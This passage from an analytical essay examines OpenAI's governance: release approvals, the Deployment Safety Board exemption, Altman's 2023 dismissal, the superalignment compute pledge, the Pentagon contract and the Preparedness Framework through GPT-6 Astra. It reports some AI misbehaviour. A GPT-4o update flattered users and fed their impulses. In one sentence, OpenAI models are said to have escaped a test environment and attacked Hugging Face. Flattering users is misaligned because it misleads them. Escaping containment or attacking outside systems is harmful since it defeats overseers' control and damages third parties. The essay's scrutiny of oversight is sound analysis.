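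Murati's testimony is first-hand evidence of what Altman said to her and what she did next. It is weaker evidence that Altman lied, since he could have misunderstood a conversation with Kwon, or heard a tentative view and repeated it as a firm one. The advice could also have come from another lawyer. When OpenAI's attorney asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then the company's chief scientist, whether Kwon had still been general counsel at the time, Sutskever couldn't remember.

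Two pieces of evidence count against the last possibility. A memo Sutskever wrote for the directors in 2023 has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", which suggests that Altman had attributed the opinion to Kwon personally. And according to thezvi's summary of Hagey's reporting, the company's head lawyer denied having said what Altman claimed.

Most of the apparent corroboration in Sutskever's memo comes from Murati. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, Sutskever says all the screenshots in the relevant section of the memo came from her. He had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, and realised in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman supported or opposed the review. Asked about relying on second-hand knowledge, Sutskever called it "an invitation for further investigation".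 He also said he had learned no new facts that changed his view.

The three accounts of the exemption, in Murati's testimony, Sutskever's memo and Hagey's reporting, may provide only a little more information than one would. They may share a source, like five executives who have all read the same test report. The most useful addition would be sworn testimony from Kwon on what he told Altman, or the messages themselves.

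Peters's article contains no reply from Altman on the exemption. When *The Verge* asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said they were the better people to ask. When Altman took the stand, Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and have that control pass to his children.

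Whatever Altman believed, the review happened because Murati checked what she had heard. If she had accepted it, GPT-4 Turbo would apparently have skipped the DSB because of one conversation, and anyone who asked later would have heard that the lawyers had cleared it.

It also mattered that Murati could send the model to the DSB herself. At a company where any senior executive can request a review, an exemption escapes review only if none of them requests one. If three executives hear about a doubtful exemption and each independently has a 50% chance of checking it, it goes unchecked one time in eight. If two of them always trust the chief executive's account, it goes unchecked half the time. A rule that every exemption needs a written opinion, sent by the lawyer directly to the DSB, would protect the process better than relying on executives to check, because nobody would have to doubt the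 chief executive to apply it.

Murati called her criticism of Altman "completely management related" and did not present the episode as being about a dangerous model. She said that she had wanted him to lead with clarity and not undermine her ability to do her job. Her broader worry, she said, was about Altman telling one person one thing and another person the opposite. Such a habit is especially damaging to a review process in which one executive can learn only from another whether a step is required.

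### The directors dismiss Altman

By autumn 2023 the directors had several reasons to doubt what they were being told. McCauley testified that they had little confidence that the information they received allowed them to make informed decisions. TechCrunch lists the Indian test and worries about undisclosed conflicts of interest among the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. Altman was also in a personal dispute with Toner, who had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner has said that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever testified that he had discussed Toner's departure with Altman and had supported it at one point.

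The directors did hear from managers below the chief executive, but those managers seem not to have felt the protection from reprisals that Fama and Jensen had in mind. At the request of the independent directors, Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", illustrated mostly with screenshots from Murati. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would otherwise make the directors' discussions "disappear". A second memo criticised Greg Brockman, the company's president and board chairman.

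On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive.

Altman's dismissal lasted less than a week. The directors were reluctant to explain it, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain it or resign, or the executive team would quit. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman. McCauley testified that the crisis coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, and that the directors reversed course as staff sided with Altman while Microsoft worked to restore the old arrangement. Altman returned, and most of the directors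 who had voted against him left the board.

Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. "OpenAI was at catastrophic risk of falling apart," she said. Fortune (2026) describes a text exchange from those days in which Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and Murati replied, "Sam this is very bad." Her positions are compatible, since a person can think that a chief executive undermines colleagues and also that dismissing him without explanation will destroy the company.

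The directors were able to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the decision last because they needed staff who would keep working and a partner that would keep cooperating, and both preferred Altman. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over who ran OpenAI, but real authority lay largely with people who could leave or stop cooperating.

A more hopeful reading is that the directors lost because they handled the dismissal badly. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. According to thezvi, the directors kept quiet partly to protect Murati as their source, and the silence turned both her and the staff against them. They might have prevailed if they had prepared a public explanation and a willing successor. But they would have needed to win over the employees within days, which is a lot to ask of the body meant to be the final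 check on a release.

### What the law firm found

After Altman's return, the new board formed a committee to oversee a review of what had happened. OpenAI (2023) said the committee's two members, Taylor (the board's new chair) and Summers, interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale. According to OpenAI, the firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. OpenAI released a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the full report.

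WilmerHale concluded that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to his dismissal. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", according to the company announcement quoted in Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. It also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith but had not anticipated the instability that followed, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) reported.

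That last finding may be compatible with the evidence about the DSB, although the two seem to conflict. Toner has denied that the directors acted because a technological advance frightened them, and Campbell did not consider the model in India very risky. A director could believe that GPT-4 was safe enough and still object to being told that the DSB had approved three features when it had approved one. WilmerHale could reasonably have classified such an objection as a matter of trust. If it did, we can learn little from the finding about whether the review process was working, because a process can fail even when the model is not dangerous.

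The summary is hard to assess without the full report. WilmerHale had far better access to documents than any journalist, and Toner and McCauley both gave evidence. But the firm worked for a committee of the board that had taken over after Altman's return, and readers of the summary can't tell what the firm's lawyers thought of the GPT-4 approvals, the test in India or the exemption for GPT-4 Turbo. In May 2024, two months after the review ended, OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, a new board committee to oversee major releases, according to its *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025).

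### The verdict

The trial did not settle these questions either. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its decision and dismissed the claims, saying "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (DW).

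OpenAI and Altman won the case, but the verdict neither confirmed nor rejected Murati's account. Even a ruling on the merits might not have addressed the DSB, since Musk's claim was about OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a for-profit company. The jury did not have to decide whether Altman misrepresented the lawyers' advice, though the question was relevant to his credibility as a witness.

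## Promises and deals announced before the company had agreed the means

The Deployment Safety Board reviewed models, so it had no say over other commitments OpenAI's leaders made. Between 2023 and 2026 they announced a research budget, a change in what ChatGPT would write, and a military contract. They seem to have announced each one before the company had reached all the internal agreement it needed to carry it out.

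### The superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the two researchers who would lead the team, wrote the announcement and did not name the executive who would provide the chips.

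Altman had argued for creating the team that spring, according to the *New Yorker* investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. The magazine put the pledge's potential value at more than a billion dollars.

Less than a year later, the team no longer existed. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI's leaders reassessed the company's compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

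The *New Yorker* later reported that the team received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on it or closely with it. One researcher said that most of this was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

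Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over priorities had reached a "breaking point", as OODA Loop reported, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". In the passages of their reply that Kahn quotes, they favour testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones, and do not mention the 20%.

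Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or shares. Leike spoke publicly and knew better than almost anyone what the team had received, though he was a party to the dispute. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but one said it had existed from the start. The sources agreed that nobody remaining on the team had enough standing to argue successfully for its share, so the pledge seems to have depended on Sutskever's influence.

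### What 20% could mean

Sutskever and Leike did not say how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so outsiders could not calculate what a fifth of it would be. "Secured" might cover only chips already running, or it might include capacity that OpenAI had ordered but would not receive for years.

The words "to date" tie the promise to the 2023 total. That is reasonable, since a company can hardly promise a fixed share of chips it has not yet bought. But the promised amount becomes a smaller share of OpenAI's compute as the total grows. If the total doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 compute would be 10% of it after one year and 2.5% after three. Someone who learned in 2026 that alignment research was getting 3% of compute could not tell from that number whether OpenAI was keeping its promise.

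The timing was just as vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possibilities. Suppose, for illustration, that by July 2023 OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute a year.

| What the pledge might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
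| 2% a year, then the rest at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

If the company's total compute had stayed at 100 units, a team with 1% to 2% of it would have received one or two units in its first year. That is at most a tenth of what "20% every year" requires, but it could be consistent with a plan that left most of the compute to the end. Growth would do little to make up the shortfall under the "20% every year" reading, because for 2% of OpenAI's compute to equal a fifth of the 2023 total, the company would have needed ten times as much compute in under a year.

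OpenAI could wait until the pledge's fourth year to fulfil it, which made the pledge very hard to break before then. That year began in July 2026, more than two years after OpenAI dissolved the team.

OpenAI could also argue that the promise might cover alignment research anywhere in the company, not only the team's work. The announcement assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and Sutskever and Leike wrote that they expected "many teams to contribute". In her reported answer to Leike, however, Murati did not say that other teams were using the compute.

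Sutskever and Leike had a public promise of compute, but the people who ran the quarterly budget had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Each refusal could look like an ordinary choice between competing projects, so nobody had to announce that the company was overriding its pledge. This looks more like fragmented decision rights than executive freelancing, since some people could promise compute and others could withhold it. OpenAI published the pledge as a company, and there is no evidence that the two researchers acted without their colleagues' agreement.

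Outsiders could check a compute pledge if it stated an amount for each quarter and named the executive who had to explain any shortfall. Similar detail would make later promises easier to judge, such as OpenAI's September 2026 pledge to give outside evaluators access.

### Erotica for verified adults

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced on X that OpenAI would relax ChatGPT's restrictions. According to Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”*, he wrote that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had new tools. OpenAI would therefore "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults". The change was due in December, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*.

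That gave OpenAI between seven and eleven weeks to have age checks good enough to keep children out. Altman said the company was confident it could do this (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*). The investor Mark Cuban thought the plan was reckless and would cost OpenAI the trust of parents and schools (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*). Altman defended the decision by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

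It is unclear whom Altman consulted before he posted. Reports from March 2026 describe opposition from staff, advisers and investors. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the *Financial Times* on the two main worries, which were that a sexual chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and that minors could see the material. LatestLY's *OpenAI Adult Mode Postponed for ChatGPT* mentions friction with internal safety advisers.

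These reports do not establish whether the advisers objected before October or only afterwards. If they objected beforehand, Altman heard their advice and went ahead, which a chief executive may well be entitled to do. If they first learned of the plan from X, he committed the company without consulting them. Even that would be freelancing only if OpenAI had an agreed process for such decisions.

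In February 2024, many OpenAI employees learned from the *Wall Street Journal* that Altman was planning a chip venture that would need $5 trillion to $7 trillion. According to *New Yorker* passages quoted by thezvi, Altman insisted at an internal meeting that safety teams had been "looped in", and Leike sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that they had approved the plan. The quoted passages don't include a reply from Altman.

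OpenAI did not release the new mode in December. It moved the target to the first quarter of 2026, then postponed it again in March, citing higher-priority projects. On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. TechSpot reported that OpenAI confirmed this and again said it was concentrating on other products.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since it closed its video app Sora the same week and gave the same reason. The objections probably mattered too, because a feature that worries staff, advisers and investors is an obvious candidate when a company is looking for things to cut.

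The missing decision right in this case was over product policy, specifically what ChatGPT may write and whether the age checks worked well enough to allow it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't settle either question, because it deals with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths. The people who objected may have persuaded Altman or just outlasted his interest in the plan, but there is no sign that any of them had the power to refuse it.

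### The agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI had worked for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, since the summer of 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an initial contract worth up to $200 million. In early February 2026, OpenAI also agreed to offer ChatGPT on the military platform Genai.mil. The company had deliberated for months over whether employees would accept this, according to people who spoke to Albergotti for *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026).

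The next agreement, which put OpenAI's models on classified networks, came together in days. Anthropic was negotiating a contract for similar work and wanted it to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On Tuesday 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to drop its conditions. Altman called Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, on Wednesday, and they had a rough framework within a day, according to *New York Times* reporting relayed by The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*.

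On Thursday night Altman wrote in an internal memo that he would seek "red lines" against the same two uses, according to a journalist who obtained the memo and whose article Briefly excerpted. On Friday afternoon he told a staff meeting that an agreement was emerging (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" shortly after its deadline passed and ordered military contractors to cut ties with it. At about 10 p.m. Altman and Michael were settling the last details by phone. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) carried Altman's announcement at 10:12 p.m. Washington time.

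OpenAI's decision seems to have taken longer than two days. The company already had a contract with the department, and it says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had been working on safeguards for classified use and had held back until they were ready. But staff had only about a day between Altman's memo and the news that the deal was done. In RACI chart terms, Altman informed them but did not consult them. Even so, 96 employees had signed an open letter before the announcement asking OpenAI's leaders to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Gizmodo.

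Accounts differ on whether there was a signed contract when Altman made the announcement. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported at the time that there was not. Contract records that the government later released to The Intercept indicate that OpenAI signed on 27 February, the day of the announcement (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). The records seem the better evidence of the date, but they don't give the hour, so they don't show whether OpenAI signed before the announcement.

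### Three days from announcement to amendment

Criticism began at once. On Saturday 28 February, OpenAI published part of the contract, which allowed the department to use the models "for all lawful purposes" and referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called the additional restrictions "window dressing", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026).

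That evening Altman answered questions on X. He admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good", but said that OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI industry.

Many of the questions over the weekend concerned data about Americans that the government can buy, such as the location of their phones. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the company could not protect against an agency buying such data, though the contract prohibited mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Altman then approached Michael to rework the contract. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published new wording that barred deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. The earlier text had referred only to "private information". OpenAI had again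 announced terms before signing them, according to Axios's sources, who said that both sides had agreed the change but not yet formally signed it.

In a message to employees that Monday, which he also posted on X, Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday". He said he had been trying to avoid a much worse outcome, but that the deal "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

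Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that some staff wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and explain it to worried colleagues. OpenAI had said that government rules prevented it from publishing the full text.

Outsiders still have trouble establishing what the parties agreed. The records released to The Intercept included a version of the contract that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said this was the department's draft and that OpenAI had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The department said the phrase appears in no active contract. The Intercept discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section of the 27 February amendment.

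### Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI in November 2024 to lead its hardware work, resigned on 7 March. In a post quoted by Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal weapons without human authorization were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She supported a role for AI in national security and said she had "deep respect" for Altman and the team.

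She called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost" and said that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI replied that the agreement offered "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and made its red lines clear.

Altman had already admitted to rushing, but not to leaving the guardrails undefined. OpenAI says that Friday's contract contained its red lines and that Monday's wording made them more explicit. The amendment partly supports Kalinowski's account, because it dealt with purchased data, an issue Anthropic had been pressing in its own talks. But nothing published suggests that she took part in the negotiations, so her statement is better evidence of how the process looked to a senior colleague than of what the negotiators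 had considered.

The missing decision right in this case was over the contract's terms. Altman himself negotiated with Michael, though he was not working entirely alone, since Mulligan and Sasha Baker, the head of national security policy, spoke at Friday's staff meeting. But in its public account, OpenAI does not identify a lawyer, safety reviewer or board committee that had to approve the wording. People outside the company cannot say whether Altman broke the internal rule because they do not know what it was.

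### Committing first and correcting later

Chief executives need to be able to commit a company quickly. Counterparties want to negotiate with someone who can say yes, and a company that sends every sentence to a committee will lose deals to faster rivals. Altman made a version of this argument about the Pentagon contract. He compared the contract changes to OpenAI's habit of releasing products and improving them afterwards, and said on X, as Axios reported, that "we will continue to learn and refine as we go".

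The record partly supports him. OpenAI never launched the erotica feature, so whatever was wrong with the plan did no harm to users. The Pentagon accepted new wording within three days. Speed may even have helped OpenAI get that deal, since the Pentagon had refused Anthropic a guarantee about commercial data on the Friday and gave OpenAI something similar only after a public outcry. A slower, more careful negotiation might have ended with no deal, or with a worse one that nobody noticed.

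But correction depends on who has the power to make it. OpenAI could drop the erotica plan by itself, but it needed the Pentagon's consent to change the military contract. The superalignment researchers depended on OpenAI's leaders to provide the compute they had promised, and those leaders had more pressing uses for the chips. In the *New Yorker* passages that thezvi quotes, Leike calls the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool". If he is right, the pledge helped OpenAI keep researchers, who then suffered much of the harm when the compute did not arrive.

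Whether the haste over the Pentagon deal was justified depends partly on what the deal achieved. Altman told questioners on X that OpenAI would "look like geniuses" if it calmed the dispute and would otherwise seem "rushed and uncareful". Hegseth went ahead with Anthropic's designation in March, and it stood until a federal judge overturned it in late August, as The Intercept reported. The dispute might have gone even worse without OpenAI's deal, but the deal did not prevent the designation, which Altman said he opposed.

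A company can also move quickly without making its commitment final. Altman could have announced on the Friday night that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on principles, and that the contract would follow once OpenAI's lawyers and safety staff had approved the text. He could have said that erotica would be allowed once the age checks passed a stated test, instead of promising it for December. Michael might have insisted on a finished deal that night, and a conditional promise makes a weaker headline. But conditional promises would have given the people who had to carry them out a chance to refuse.

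## OpenAI's release approvals from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2

OpenAI's model releases have a published approval process, unlike its Pentagon contract. The company published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, a few weeks after its board fired and then reinstated Altman. It has changed the process several times since.

### How the approval chain changed

Under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI scored each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act without human help. It could release a model only if the model scored medium or lower with its safeguards on. A Preparedness team ran the tests. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the results and sent its reports to the company's leadership and board at the same time. The chief executive or a delegate made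 the decision, and the board could reverse it.

In April 2025 OpenAI kept that order but changed the test for release. It stopped repeating the capability tests on a model with its safeguards on, which it called a "flawed approach", and now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It had a good reason, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if a determined user could get round the refusals. But a director can check a score of "medium" more easily than a judgement that the safeguards are sufficient.

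The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

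The clause "OpenAI Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation" has survived from the framework's first version. OpenAI may have wanted to stop a slow or divided committee from blocking releases simply by not reaching a view. A fast-moving danger might also require a decision within hours, but the framework has a separate fast track for emergencies, and the clause is not limited to them. It applies to releasing a model that the SAG has not finished reviewing as well as to withdrawing one.

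The board's access to information also changed. In 2023 OpenAI promised that directors would receive the relevant documents without having to ask. Under the 2025 text, the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) "will be given visibility into processes" and can demand reports. A director who has to ask must first suspect that something is missing, as Toner did with the Deployment Safety Board's (DSB) approvals.

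OpenAI formed the SSC in May 2024. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reports that the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman led it with Altman, and that its job was to make recommendations to the full board. In any disputed release, Altman therefore made the decision as chief executive, helped review it as a committee member, and voted on the committee's advice as a director.

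Altman left the committee that September. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board* that it would become an independent "Board oversight committee" with authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but not of its board, since its members are all directors.

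OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave this authority a firmer legal basis. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit company, and the SSC remained a committee of the Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing the change. According to Delaware's attorney general, these commitments allow the SSC to require extra safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair can't sit on the for-profit's board but can observe its meetings.

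Altman can replace the Safety Advisory Group's members, but he can't take back the Safety and Security Committee's power without the board's help and a confrontation with two state governments. That power is therefore much closer to a binding sign-off than anything in the Preparedness Framework, though it falls short because a release can go ahead if the committee does nothing.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the SSC could request delays until OpenAI had taken certain precautions. He declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how often it has used this power.

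### A week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could interpret images and hold a spoken conversation, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference began. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) did not yet exist, so the only formal checks were the five-month-old Preparedness Framework and the full board.

GPT-4 went through six months of testing before its release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says it's charting a "path to AGI"*. The team that tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks had about a week. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that staff felt pressure to finish by the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One person told the paper that "we basically failed at the process".

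An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the Preparedness team told the *Post* that a week had been long enough to complete the tests, but that the schedule was tight and the company was rethinking its approach.

That September, sources told *The Wall Street Journal* that executives had wanted to launch before Google's conference, and that the testers had nine days, worked 20-hour shifts and had no time to double-check their results. The first results suggested that the model was safe enough, but the sources said a further analysis after the launch found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion.

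OpenAI gave a milder verdict in GPT-4o's system card, the document in which it reports a model's safety tests. The card rated the model "medium" for persuasion and "low" in the other three areas, so OpenAI's rules permitted the release. The *Journal*'s sources may have had a stricter internal standard in mind, or the two analyses may have differed. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch, so the public could see the evidence only after millions of people had used the model.

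The launch date constrained OpenAI much more than the launch party did. The party has probably attracted more attention than it deserves, since any company with a launch date will book a room and can always cancel it. If the tests had gone badly on the last day, the chief executive would have had to give up the chance to upstage Google because of results that nobody had had time to check. A tester who wanted a delay would have needed a very clear finding, which is hard to get in a rushed week.

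No public account of the launch describes the SAG recommending against release or Altman overriding it. The framework gave the testers no say over the schedule, so they could work under severe pressure without anyone breaking a rule.

The pressure continued after GPT-4o. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the paper that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI made a similar defence in the framework it published that month, which relies on automated tests that can keep up with more frequent releases. Automation may well let a team do in a week what used to take a month, but it helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

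### The update that flattered users

OpenAI ran into that problem with an update to GPT-4o, by then the standard model in ChatGPT. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI, one of the training changes rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company thinks this and other changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. The standard tests before launch looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing a small share of users who got the new version with everyone else, and those users seemed to like it.

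Some of the expert testers, however, whose job was to talk to the model and judge whether it behaved well, reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so the testers had no figures to support their impression. The company weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

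The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because many people enjoy flattery and a test of what users like will tend to count it as an improvement. The thumbs-up ratings used in training had much the same bias. OpenAI had in effect trained the model to please users and then tested it by measuring whether they were pleased. It overruled the expert testers, who were the only source of evidence without this bias.

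It is unclear who decided to launch the update. OpenAI says only that "we" did. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025 that a team responsible for the model's behaviour had thought the update was too eager to please, and that users who received it in testing were more likely to come back every day. That would have given OpenAI a commercial reason to launch it, in addition to its good test results. But neither account identifies an executive who heard the objection and rejected it, and the disagreement may never have reached Altman.

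OpenAI moved quickly once the problem was public. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Users had the faulty version for around four days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, invite some users to try updates early, develop tests for flattery and announce even minor updates. The first promise mattered most because it meant that a tester's impression could, in principle, outweigh good A/B test results.

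These promises were not part of the Preparedness Framework, which apparently did not require the SAG to review the update. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks that the framework tracks, on the grounds that it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The framework also covers a minor update only if the model has become unexpectedly more capable, and a more flattering model isn't necessarily more capable.

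How OpenAI classified a model could also determine whether the public saw a safety report. On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which was better at programming than GPT-4o, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. That may have been fair, since OpenAI already had more capable models. But the framework OpenAI issued the next day applies to "every frontier model" it plans to release externally, and the company itself decides which models qualify.

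### What happened to the Preparedness team

OpenAI disbanded the Preparedness team, which had done the testing, at the end of July 2026 and divided its duties among senior staff in existing teams, the *Financial Times* reported. Biological and cyber risks now had separate owners, according to the report, as relayed in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The company reportedly presented the change as streamlining before selling shares to the public. The change came weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

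OpenAI disputes the word "disbanded". A spokesperson told The Next Web that "we have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added this reply the day after publication and admitted that the outlet should have asked for comment first. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

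The two sides largely agree on the arrangement but disagree about what to call it. Specialists in each risk now work in different teams and answer to Jain. This could improve the testing, because a cyber specialist who works alongside the engineers will probably hear about a new capability sooner. It could also make combined risks harder to see, such as a model that is good at hacking and also inclined to ignore instructions. Jain is presumably now the person who has to put the teams' findings together.

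The change broke no rule in the 2025 framework. The 2023 version had given the Preparedness team its own duties, but the 2025 version's appendix on decision-making assigns responsibilities only to the SAG, the company's leadership and the SSC. Management could therefore reorganise the testers without changing the formal approval chain. In practice, the SAG's advice depends on the reports it receives, so whoever organises the testers has some influence over that advice.

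### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

A few days after the reorganisation, OpenAI had to apply its rules to their hardest case so far. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded from its tests of Astra, a model still in development, that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities", as it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It released the model as GPT-6 Astra four weeks later.

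| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces the finding, adds safety tests and pauses internal work that misses stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it is rewriting its safety framework and has paused its largest planned training run |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run after setting new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
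| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations |

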